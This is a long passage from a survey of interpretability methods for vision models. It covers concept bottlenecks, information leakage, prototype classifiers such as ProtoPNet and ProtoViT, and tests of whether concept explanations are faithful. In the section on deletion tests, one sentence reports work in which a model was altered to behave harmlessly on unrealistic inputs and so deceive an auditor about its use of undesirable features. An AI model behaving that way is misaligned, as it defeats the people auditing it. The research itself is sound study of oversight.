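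Their test replaces the trained classifier with the correct rule, for instance that an object is a red striped square if it is red, striped and square. This rule can't compensate for bad concept scores. The backbone for every row in the table was a small five-layer convolutional network. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO supplied only the concept labels. All figures are percentages.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
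|---|---|---|---|
| correct labels, same kind of image | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| correct labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| correct labels, several objects of which at least one has the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| correct labels, dissimilar images such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| correct labels with 25 per cent random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
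| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained classifier is nearly perfect in every row, even where the concept scores are almost useless. With concepts learned from dissimilar images, the correct rule gets only 21 per cent of the classes right. With labels from Grounding DINO, it gets 4 per cent, close to the 3 per cent expected from guessing.

Concept accuracy can also be misleading. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any given image, and a model that always answered "absent" would be right most of the time. This probably explains how Grounding DINO's labels could lead to 85 per cent concept accuracy but almost no correct classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector rarely recognised the concepts in these images. They attribute this to its training on natural photographs, which look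 nothing like geometric shapes on a white background. The 4 per cent is therefore weak evidence about Grounding DINO's labels for birds or cars, and the gap between the last two columns is the more general result.

#### Concepts learned from different images

The drop to 21 per cent is a case of covariate shift. "Striped" means the same thing in both sets of images, but the images look different, so the direction that separates striped from plain patterns may not separate striped from plain objects. A post-hoc CBM that learns "striped" from Broden's textures and applies it to birds could fail for the same reason.

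Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

$$J_{\mathrm{task}} \le J_{\mathrm{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

$J_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the concept layer's average error on the task images, and $J_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is its average error on the images used to train it on the concept. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples, and $\lambda$ is small if one rule could fit both sets. The important term is $\hat{d}$, which measures the difference between the two sets of images. To estimate it, one trains a simple classifier on their activations to tell the two sets apart. Then $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the classifier's error rate. The value is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right.

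On Elements, these estimates had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the change in concept error between the two sets. The check is practical because it needs no concept labels for the task, but it is better for comparing datasets than for giving guarantees. Broden's textures are probably easy to tell from bird photographs, and once $\hat{d}$ is near 2, the bound is uninformative because it allows an average error of about 1.

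#### Labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Labelling the task's own images with CLIP or a detector avoids covariate shift but introduces wrong labels. The row with random errors shows that the number of wrong labels is not the most important factor. If 25 per cent of labels are flipped at random, 75 per cent of images with stripes are still labelled "striped", compared with 25 per cent of images without them, so the concept layer can learn the right distinction from the correct majority.

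Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose a labelling model says "boat" whenever it sees water. The concept layer then learns to detect water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, at the point where training on the model's labels $\tilde{c}$ stops, the slope of the loss for the correct labels $c^*$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x)) \otimes a(x)\right]$$

where $a(x)$ is the backbone's activation and $\otimes$ means multiplying every label error by every activation. If the average of all these products is zero, the concept layer is also optimal for the correct labels. This happens if the labels are right, or if their errors have no systematic relation to what the backbone detects.

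They therefore propose measuring the correlation between label errors and activations. This correlation can't rank labelling models on its own, because it ignores how large the errors are. Grounding DINO ranked best by this measure, with an average of 0.142 against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, but it did worst by far when they applied the correct rule, and DINOv3 did best. Measuring the correlation also requires correct concept labels, which users of label-free CBMs usually don't have.

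### CLIP scores may ignore the right region

A similar problem occurs with CLIP on real photographs. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin et al., 2025) tests whether CLIP's score for a concept depends on the concept being visible. It compares three groups of photographs: those from a class that normally has the concept (such as a fox and its tail) where the concept is visible, those from the same class where it isn't, and those from a class that never has it. The table gives the average CLIP score for the concept in each group.

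| Dataset | Usual class, concept visible | Usual class, concept not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the photographs without the concept scored higher than those with it. Random scoring would give 0.50, and CLIP does no better than that on CUB. Its scores clearly separate the usual class from the other one, but they hardly change when the concept is absent.

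This makes the explanation nearly circular. A CBM is supposed to recognise a bird species from its beak and wings. If CLIP's score for "hooked beak" is high because the photograph resembles a species that has one, the model has recognised the species first and inferred the beak from it. A user who reads "hooked beak: 0.9" would wrongly assume that the model had found the beak. Annotators may have missed parts that are visible in some photographs, which would narrow the gap between the first two columns, but this is unlikely to account for almost all of it.

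Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI, which relies on the structure of CLIP's ViT. Because of the residual connections, the final CLS token is a sum of everything the layers have added to it. The CLIP score $S$ for image $I$ and text $T$ therefore splits into

$$S(I, T) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon$$

where $A_{i,l,h}$ is the part that attention head $h$ in layer $l$ took from token $i$, and $\epsilon$ collects the MLPs' additions and the starting value. CHILI first removes isolated bright points with a filter, because they come from the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues found. It then separates what remains into a part related to the object and a part related to its surroundings, and keeps only the first for the concept score. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that CBMs built this way lose only a little accuracy.

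The split still relies on token positions. If information about an object has spread over many background tokens, as Shi and colleagues found, a filter that removes isolated points will miss it.

### Leakage: defect or necessity?

Even correct concept scores can contain information beyond the named concepts, which is called leakage. In the Elements experiment, the trained classifier used this extra information when every concept was predicted correctly. Suppose a CBM gives "black wings" a score of 0.81 for crows and 0.86 for ravens. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but a classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart.

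Most researchers regard leakage as a defect. Users cannot tell from the concept scores how the model reached its prediction. Changing a score from 0.81 to 1 may also destroy the hidden information, which makes interventions unpredictable. Leakage may also let the classifier rely on accidental correlations in the training data.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are incomplete. If "scales" is not on the list, for example, a strict CBM can't reliably identify reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks (sufficiency) and each named concept stays in its own part of the representation, so that an intervention changes only that concept (localisation).

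His main example is a CBM for CUB with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, plus 500 unnamed numbers that can encode any information. He adds to its training loss the classification error after setting all named concepts to their correct values. The comparison model has the same 22 concepts, no extra numbers and very little leakage.

| | Strict CBM | CBM with 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy (%) | 47.6 | 73.3 |
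| Concept quality (ROC-AUC, %) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The leaky model also responded well to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each class in the leaky and strict models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two strict CBMs trained with different random seeds shared 4.5. A leaky model trained without the extra loss term shared only 2.0 with the strict one. He concludes that leakage does not necessarily make a model less interpretable by the measures researchers normally use.

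The defence is convincing about accuracy and refutes the claim that leakage always prevents useful interventions, but it is less convincing about explanation. Both models use the same 22 concepts, so most of the extra 26 points of accuracy must come from the unnamed numbers, which a user can't read. Five large weights can also matter less than 500 small ones combined. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but replies that a strict CBM with an incomplete concept list explains no more and predicts much worse. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for classification, but someone who wants to know what the model recognised would also need to know how much of each prediction came from the unnamed numbers.

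#### When correcting a concept makes things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, test the defence in a more realistic setting in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss term covers only the case where a user corrects every concept, but a busy user will correct two or three.

They prove that correcting a concept score can increase the classifier's error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. In a simplified case, the right output is 1, but the concept score is 0.6 when it should be 1. The classifier has learned to compensate by adding a second number, 0.4, that isn't tied to any named concept. If a user corrects the concept score to 1, the second number stays at 0.4 and the output rises from 1 to 1.4.

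To see how often this happens in practice, Verghese and colleagues trained CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Corrections tended to do more harm when the set of concepts revealed less about the species.

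They add a second term to the loss, which penalises any increase caused by correcting one more concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\right)\right]$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the loss after correcting the set of concepts $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The method samples both $S$ and $i$ at random during training. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Class accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent.

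The percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because they count any increase in the loss, however small. They are also averages over many photographs, so a user who corrects one concept in one photograph can still change the prediction from right to wrong, even if that correction is harmless on average.

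## Prototype classifiers: explaining by comparison with training patches

A prototype classifier compares the patches of a new image with learned vectors, called prototypes, and shows the user a training patch for each prototype. The explanation is of the form "this part of the bird looks like that part of a bird in the training set". Unlike a concept bottleneck, a prototype classifier doesn't need a list of named concepts.

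### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the design as ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network). A convolutional backbone turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 locations with a vector at each. Every class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. For each prototype $p$, the network measures the distance to all 49 location vectors $z$ and keeps the closest match:

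$$g_p = \max_z \, \log\frac{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and an exact match gives 9.2. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.5, and the wing matched another with 4.4.

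The class score is a weighted sum of these similarities. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Training then has three stages:

1. The backbone and the prototypes learn together. Besides the usual classification loss, one term pulls at least one location in each image towards a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes all locations away from the prototypes of other classes.
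2. Prototype projection replaces each prototype with the nearest location vector from the training images of its class.
3. The last layer learns its final weights, with a penalty that moves most of the negative ones close to zero. Class scores then consist mainly of evidence for the class.

Projection makes the prototypes visible by replacing each one with the vector of one location in one training photograph. Before this step, a prototype may not match any real image. Chen and colleagues prove that projection can't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move little enough and the winning class leads by a wide enough margin. To display a prototype, they enlarge its similarity map to the size of the training photograph and draw a box around the top 5 per cent of values.

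On cropped photographs of birds, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six backbones. As in a concept bottleneck, the explanation is exact only for the steps after the backbone.

### Prototypes that drift into the background

ProtoPNet's display relies on each location vector describing the corresponding place in the photograph, but a ViT's patch tokens may not do this. In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied ProtoPNet's prototype layer to a ViT's patch tokens. In their example photographs, the similarity maps broke up into scattered spots, many of them on the background. For a red-winged blackbird, two prototypes strongly matched the area around the bird. Xue and colleagues call this prototype distraction.

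The main failure is in the explanation, since adding the prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. With DeiT-Small, a ViT with 22 million parameters, accuracy on birds was 84.0 per cent with the prototypes and 84.3 per cent without them. On dog breeds and car models, accuracy was about two points lower with them.

Xue and colleagues think the prototypes learned misleading cues, such as the grass that dogs often stand on. The tokens over the grass could instead contain information about the dog, as may be the case with the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2. A similarity map can't distinguish between these explanations. One would have to cover the dog, then the grass, and see which change lowers the similarity.

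*ProtoMask* (2025), which uses image segmentation to guide prototype learning, names ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT as two earlier models that combine a transformer backbone with separate prototypes for each class.

### ProtoPFormer: one set for the whole object, one for its parts

ProtoPFormer compares global prototypes with the CLS token and local prototypes with the patch tokens. For birds, it has ten prototypes of each kind per species. It adds the class scores from the two sets using fixed weights. In one photograph of an indigo bunting, the global prototypes gave a slightly higher score to the boat-tailed grackle, but the local prototypes matched the indigo head and belly and the black feet, which corrected the prediction.

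A foreground mask keeps the local prototypes away from the background. Each patch is scored by attention rollout up to the second-to-last layer. Of the 196 patches, the mask keeps the 81 highest-scoring for birds and dogs, and the 121 highest-scoring for cars. The last layer's attention excludes the other patches, and the local prototypes can match only those the mask keeps.

An extra loss term makes each similarity map more compact by modelling it as a two-dimensional Gaussian and penalising Gaussians that are too wide. It also penalises prototypes of the same class whose Gaussians are too close together, so that one might settle on the head and another on the feet.

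The published maps look much tidier, with clear peaks on heads and bellies. But the training explicitly rewards compact maps in different places, so their tidiness is weak evidence that the information comes from those places. The mask also acts only in the last layer, after the tokens it keeps have absorbed information from the background in earlier layers.

A more basic problem is that ProtoPFormer skips projection. Xue and colleagues found that projection lowered accuracy with ViT backbones, and they regard their prototypes as summaries of the whole training set. Users can still look up the training patch nearest to a prototype, but it may be far away. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that such a prototype is just an arbitrary vector with no clear interpretation. That may be too harsh when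 the nearest patch is very close, but users would need to know the distance. Ma and colleagues also object to the global prototypes, because the CLS token doesn't correspond to any region to show users.

### ProtoViT: prototypes made of several small parts

Ma and colleagues' own model, ProtoViT, restores projection and divides each prototype into four part vectors. Four small patches can follow the shape of a tail or wing, whereas a single rectangle often covers several features of a bird.

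The model first subtracts the CLS token from every patch token, to bring out what distinguishes the patch from the image as a whole. It then matches a prototype to the photograph in steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every part and every patch, and matches the most similar pair.
2. It sets this part and this patch aside. The next match must be within one position of the last one, horizontally, vertically or diagonally.
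3. It matches the most similar pair that is still available, and continues until all four parts have a patch.

This procedure is greedy: it takes the best option at each step, so it can miss the best total. Suppose part A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 with two neighbouring patches, and part B has similarities of 0.85 and 0.3 with them. The procedure gives A the first patch and B the second, for a total of 1.2, although the opposite pairing would give 1.65.

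Some features need fewer than four parts. ProtoViT therefore learns a switch for each part, with a loss term that penalises differences between the parts of a prototype. This encourages the model to switch off a part that doesn't fit the others. Training later rounds every switch to 0 or 1. If $n$ parts remain, the prototype's similarity is

$$s_p = \frac{4}{n} \sum_{k \text{ kept}} \cos(z_k, p_k)$$

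where $z_k$ is the patch vector matched to part $p_k$. The factor $4/n$ ensures that prototypes with fewer parts can still reach the maximum of 4.

For example, suppose a tail prototype for the barn swallow keeps three parts, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which total 2.4. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 3.2. A throat prototype keeps all four parts, with similarities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, which also total 2.4. If these were the species' only prototypes and both had a weight of 1, the class score would be 3.2 + 2.4 = 5.6. If the tree swallow class had prototype similarities of 2.9 and 2.1 with the same weights, it would score 5.0, so the model would predict a barn swallow. The real model has ten prototypes per species and learns the weights.

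### Accuracy on birds and cars

Both models use small ViTs from the DeiT and CaiT families, pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 200 bird species of CUB and on 196 car models.

| Backbone | Images | Unmodified | ProtoPNet layer | ProtoPFormer | ProtoViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | birds | 80.6 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 82.9 |
| DeiT-Small | birds | 84.3 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 85.4 |
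| CaiT-XXS-24 | birds | 84.0 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| DeiT-Tiny | cars | 86.2 | 86.8 | 88.5 | 89.0 |
| DeiT-Small | cars | 90.1 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | cars | 90.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 92.4 |

ProtoPFormer beats the unmodified backbone in every row, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. ProtoViT's lead is larger, but its bird results aren't comparable with the rest because Ma and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird. The other figures, which they took from Xue and colleagues, come from uncropped photographs. An ordinary ViT might gain just as much from cropping.

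Prototypes therefore don't have to reduce accuracy, at least when the task is to distinguish about 200 similar classes. But training also changes the backbone, so the explanation applies to the new classifier and not to the original ViT. Freezing the backbone would avoid this, but *OPAL* (2026), which presents a newer prototype model, argues that it limits the prototypes to features the backbone has already learned. This is a good reason to retrain when building a new classifier, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a ViT that is already in use.

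### What the matching patches have in common

A heatmap only marks a pelican's head, while a prototype also shows another pelican's head from the training set. The comparison narrows down which features could explain the match, because a feature that only one of the patches has is unlikely to be the reason. But both heads may have a white neck and an orange beak of the same shape, and the model doesn't show which of these features matters. People can also guess wrong, for example by assuming that hue mattered for the green Spotted Catbird prototype when it didn't.

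Nauta and colleagues, who examined that prototype, add the missing information by measuring it. They shift the hue, fade the colours, reduce the contrast, bend the image along a wave to distort shapes, or smooth away fine texture. The importance of property $i$ for prototype $j$ in image $k$ is the resulting fall in similarity:

$$\phi_{i,j,k} = g_{j,k} - \hat g_{i,j,k}$$

where $g$ is the similarity before the change and $\hat g$ the similarity after it. If the similarity falls from 5.0 to 4.8 with a different hue and to 2.0 without texture, the importances are 0.2 and 3.0. For a general description of the prototype, Nauta and colleagues average over all training images and weight each by its original similarity. Otherwise, the many photographs with no matching beak would make every property of a beak prototype look unimportant.

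The method needs only images and similarity scores, so one could also apply it to ProtoViT. But attention mixes the tokens, so a drop in similarity might come from changes outside the matched patches. The alterations also overlap somewhat, since smoothing away texture can soften edges too.

The classifier in *LucidPPN* (2024) has one branch for shape and texture, which receives a greyscale version of the photograph, and another for colour. It multiplies the two branches' maps for each prototype, so a user can see how much each branch contributed to the match. LucidPPN uses convolutional networks and, as *OPAL* points out, depends on a separate model to find the object's parts.

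A prototype can also represent several concepts at once. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that this is a frequent problem in PIP-Net, a convolutional prototype classifier, and proposes a way to split such prototypes into separate concepts. ProtoViT's coherence term partly addresses this by making the parts of a prototype resemble one another, but similar parts could still all represent the same mixture of colour and texture.

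Ma and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoViT can't explain its matches in words, and add that some features in fields such as mammography may have no natural description. An example can still help there, provided the viewer is a radiologist who can judge what the two patches have in common.

### Similar to the network, similar to the eye

A prototype explanation works only if the network treats patches as similar exactly when they look similar to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) shows that ProtoPNet can treat patches as similar when they look different to people, and as different when they look similar.

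In their clearest test, they chose half of the 200 bird species at random and saved the training photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which left traces that people barely notice. After training, they took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly and replaced them with the uncompressed versions. Similarity to the best-matching prototype dropped sharply and accuracy also fell, because the network had learned to use the compression as evidence for the species.

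The network reasonably learned to use compression, since compression did predict the species in these training images. The explanation was at fault because it showed two matching patches of a bird without indicating that file quality was involved. The same problem could arise at a hospital whose scanner leaves its own traces in the images. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that changes too small to see could make a head prototype match a bird's belly. Training on more varied or deliberately perturbed images made the networks more robust but less accurate.

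These were convolutional networks, but there is related evidence for ViTs. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, found that ProtoViT models with the two larger backbones kept most of their accuracy on birds even when the prototypes were patches of cars. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the displayed patches explain the prediction. Concept bottlenecks can also classify with meaningless concepts, probably for a similar reason.

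### Is the displayed patch the source of the score?

Even if the two patches really look alike, the similarity may depend on something outside them. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, call this spatial misalignment and define it as

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar x} \lVert s(x) - s(\bar x) \rVert$$

Here $s(x)$ is a prototype's similarity map for image $x$, and $\bar x$ is any version of $x$ changed only outside the displayed region. If $\Delta$ is zero, nothing outside the region affects the map.

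The benchmark can't try every possible change, so it searches for subtle changes outside the box that lower the similarity of the best-matching prototype. It then measures four effects. Location change is one minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area. Similarity change is the relative fall in the prototype's score, so a fall from 4 to 3 counts as 25 per cent. Rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original prototype. The fourth is the loss of accuracy.

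Sacha and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Ma and colleagues applied the benchmark to ProtoViT with a DeiT-Small backbone and compared it with models that use ResNet-34. The table includes TesNet and ProtoPool, which are successors of ProtoPNet.

| Model | Location change (%) | Similarity change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
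| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| ProtoViT | 21.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that ProtoViT is at least as robust as the convolutional models. They accept that it can be misaligned, but point out that a location in a deep convolutional network can also depend on the entire image. The results for rank and accuracy support their conclusion. On location, ProtoViT is in the middle of the group, and its matched region still moves noticeably when only the surroundings change.

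ProtoViT does better in the similarity column partly because of how it measures similarity. When the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 grows from 0.01 to 0.04, ProtoPNet's formula, again with $\epsilon$ at 0.0001, falls from 4.6 to 3.3, a drop of 29 per cent. Cosine similarity, which ProtoViT uses, falls from 0.995 to 0.98, a drop of only 1.5 per cent. Sacha and colleagues likewise suspect that TesNet's good results come mainly from its similarity function.

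The benchmark also gives only a lower limit on misalignment, because it considers only subtle changes, while the definition includes all changes. Some misalignment is built into ProtoViT, which subtracts the CLS token from every patch token. Anything that alters the CLS token therefore also alters the vectors of unchanged patches.

Sacha and colleagues propose running each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalising differences between the two similarity maps. Combined with random masking of the training images, this reduced misalignment in all four convolutional models they tested, but the second pass made training about 40 per cent longer. The same comparison could serve as a stricter test of a trained ProtoViT. If the similarity score falls sharply when only the matched patches are visible, much of the score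 probably came from the rest of the image, although the drop may also occur because a nearly empty image is an unusual input for a ViT.

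## How the faithfulness of a concept explanation is checked

One test of a prototype hides everything except the matched patches and records the effect on the score. Most tests of post-hoc concept explanations also make a change and measure its effect. A smaller group makes no such change and checks whether the explanation is enough to predict the output. A method can do well in one kind of test and badly in the other, and ViTs make some of the tests harder to interpret.

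### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the experimenter removes concepts one at a time, most important first, and records the class score after each removal. If the ranking is right, the score falls early, so a small area under the score curve is good. An insertion test starts with every concept removed and restores them in the same order. A good ranking makes the score rise early, so a large area is good.

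Suppose a ViT gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the experimenter removes three concepts one at a time. The curve through these probabilities has an average height of (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3, or about 0.37. Removing the same concepts in the opposite order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, with an average of 0.63. Both curves start and end at the same heights, so the difference comes only from the order of removal. An explanation that rates "yellow belly" at 10 and "black cap" at 2 therefore gets the same score as one that rates them at 3 and 2.

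Deletion and insertion tests can give opposite results for the same concept. Suppose either antlers or a forest is enough for a model to predict "deer". Removing the antlers from a photograph that has both doesn't change the score, but restoring only the antlers brings back the full score. Both results are correct, so both curves are worth reporting.

Methods also differ in where they remove a concept. ACE paints the concept's image region grey, while MCD fills it with generated content that fits the surroundings. CDISCO, which finds concepts by singular value decomposition (splitting a table into its main directions), includes a test that sets the model's weights for a concept to zero. CRAFT sets the concept's strength to zero, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network on it. Kumar and Ahuja found that each method came with its own test and that nobody had compared the tests.

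Studies also report faithfulness in different units, such as the area under a curve or a number of concepts. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) describes a measure called Smallest Destroying Concepts, which counts how many top concepts one must remove from the image before the prediction becomes wrong. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the experimenter removed the concepts.

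### Removing one concept without affecting others

An experimenter who removes a beak from a photograph must fill the gap with something. *What is Missing?* (2026) points out that the filling may introduce new concepts, so one can only approximate removing a concept from a natural image. A grey rectangle, for example, adds four straight edges and a flat grey surface.

Unlike deleting pixels from an image, removing a concept from an activation leaves no gap to fill, but it can weaken other concepts because their directions can overlap. Suppose the direction for "beak" is (1, 0), the direction for "feathers" is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1). If the dot product measures a concept's strength, both concepts have a strength of 2. Subtracting the beak component leaves (0, 1), which reduces the strength of "feathers" to 0.8. If the score for "bird" then falls, part of the fall may be due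 to the weakening of "feathers".

Zero isn't always a neutral value either, because a concept's complete absence is unusual if nearly every photograph contains some amount of it. The residual replacement study therefore set concepts to their median strength, and Chen and colleagues used the average. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja found that deletion scores depend on the deletion method.

Deletion can also miss evidence that comes from a concept's absence. *What is Missing?* examines neurons that respond when a concept is absent and become less active when it is added. If a model recognises a horse partly by its lack of stripes, removing concepts from a photograph of a horse will not reveal this, but adding stripes could.

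### Activations the model has never met

Real activations fill only a small part of the activation space. Training shapes how the later layers respond to that part, but they can behave erratically elsewhere. Deleting a concept may produce an activation unlike any that occurred in training, and the score may then fall because the activation is unusual, even if the concept didn't matter.

Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible to deceive an auditor. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on such inputs to make it look harmless, hiding its use of undesirable features on realistic inputs.

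Deletion tests are more reliable at the final layer than at earlier ones, so Kumar and Ahuja go too far when they reject them altogether as unreliable. In their earlier paper, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is smaller at the final layer because the class scores are a linear function of the activation. Removing a concept from the input of the classification head changes the score by exactly the amount the concept contributed, however unusual the resulting activation is. The objection applies fully to earlier layers, where attention and MLP steps still have to process the altered activation.

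Deleting randomly chosen concepts is a useful control for those layers. If random deletions of similar size lower the score as much as deletions that follow the ranking, the drop is not evidence for the ranking. Chen and colleagues' random deletions more than halved CLIP's accuracy for waterbirds on land, so deleting concepts can cause a large drop even without a ranking.

### The CLS token keeps what the patches lose

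Removing a concept from a ViT's patch tokens may have little effect if the CLS token has already collected the same information. This is probably why LAD scored only 0.02 on deletion with a ViT-B/16.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how long a part of the image can still be undone from its own patches. They ran a ViT-B/16 on pairs of images that differed in one cue, such as the background behind a bird. At a chosen layer, they replaced the tokens over the cue with the corresponding tokens from the other image, left the CLS token unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. They then computed

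$$W_\ell = \frac{z(x) - z_\ell^{\mathrm{swap}}}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $z(x)$ is the class score with the cue, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ the score without it, and $z_\ell^{\mathrm{swap}}$ the score after the swap at layer $\ell$. Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If a swap at layer 3 gives 5.3, then $W$ is 0.9, and the swap has undone most of the cue's effect. If a swap at layer 9 gives 7.7, then $W$ is only 0.1.

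On Waterbirds, $W$ dropped below the chosen threshold and stayed there from a median of 57 per cent of the network's depth, about layer 7 of 12. On UrbanCars, a similar dataset of cars with misleading backgrounds and objects, the median was 62 per cent. The depth varied between images, and half of the Waterbirds cases fell between 50 and 65 per cent. LAD changed the patch tokens just before the last layer, long after this point.

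The CLS token can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 has no such token and still became hard to correct at similar depths (61 and 66 per cent). Wang and Lu also measured what share of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location. In 83 to 89 per cent of the ViT cases, this share fell before $W$ did, so information about the cue had spread while its patches could still control the prediction. In both architectures, later edits probably fail partly because the information has already reached other locations.

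A deletion test on a ViT should therefore edit the patch tokens early or edit the CLS token as well. With an early edit, more layers can be affected by the unfamiliar activation. Editing the CLS token requires knowing which direction represents the concept in that token, and it may differ from the direction in the patch tokens. The depths that Wang and Lu report are only a rough guide to where to edit, because their experiments replaced whole image regions, whereas concept deletion removes a direction.

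### Predicting the output from the explanation

A surrogate test, such as PACE's linear faithfulness, predicts the model's output from the explanation alone. It leaves the activations unchanged, so it avoids the problems with deletion. ICE's test rebuilds the activation from the concepts and runs the original classifier on it. ConceptSHAP, which searches for concepts sufficient to predict the class, trains a small two-layer network to turn concept scores back into activations.

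A trained surrogate can make up for a poor explanation, much as a bottleneck's classifier can recover the class from random concepts. The tests for ICE and ConceptSHAP also ignore the importance scores, so an explanation could show users completely wrong scores without affecting the test results.

Kumar and Ahuja designed a test without these weaknesses, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which they published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It predicts the score of class $i$ with a plain weighted sum:

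$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h; V_i)_k$$

Here $h$ is the activation that enters the classification head, and $V_i$ contains the $K$ concept vectors for the class. $P$ is the function the explanation method uses to compute concept strengths, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance of concept $k$. If two concepts have strengths of 2 and 1 and importances of 1.5 and −0.5, the predicted score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. The surrogate needs no training, and a user could calculate its score from the numbers in the explanation.

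The formula has the same form as the classification head. The head computes a class score as $h \cdot f_i$ plus a constant, and $h \cdot f_i$ equals $\lVert f_i \rVert$ times the strength of $h$ along the direction of $f_i$. An explanation with one concept per class, the class's own weight vector, is therefore always perfectly faithful. But telling a user that the model predicted "goldfinch" because of the goldfinch direction is useless, so a good SURF result also needs evidence that people can understand the concepts.

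#### Two ways to measure the error

The first measure is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual class scores. For the second, SURF turns both sets of scores into probabilities and computes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lvert p_i - \hat p_i \rvert$$

averaged over all images. If the model gives three classes the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the surrogate gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the differences are 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Half their sum is 0.2, although both have the same top class.

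Kumar and Ahuja measure the error in both the scores and the probabilities because each measure can miss large mistakes. The error in the scores weights every class equally, so a mistake on the predicted class barely affects it when there are a hundred others. The error in the probabilities depends mostly on the predicted class and can be small despite large mistakes on unlikely classes.

#### Randomising the explanation

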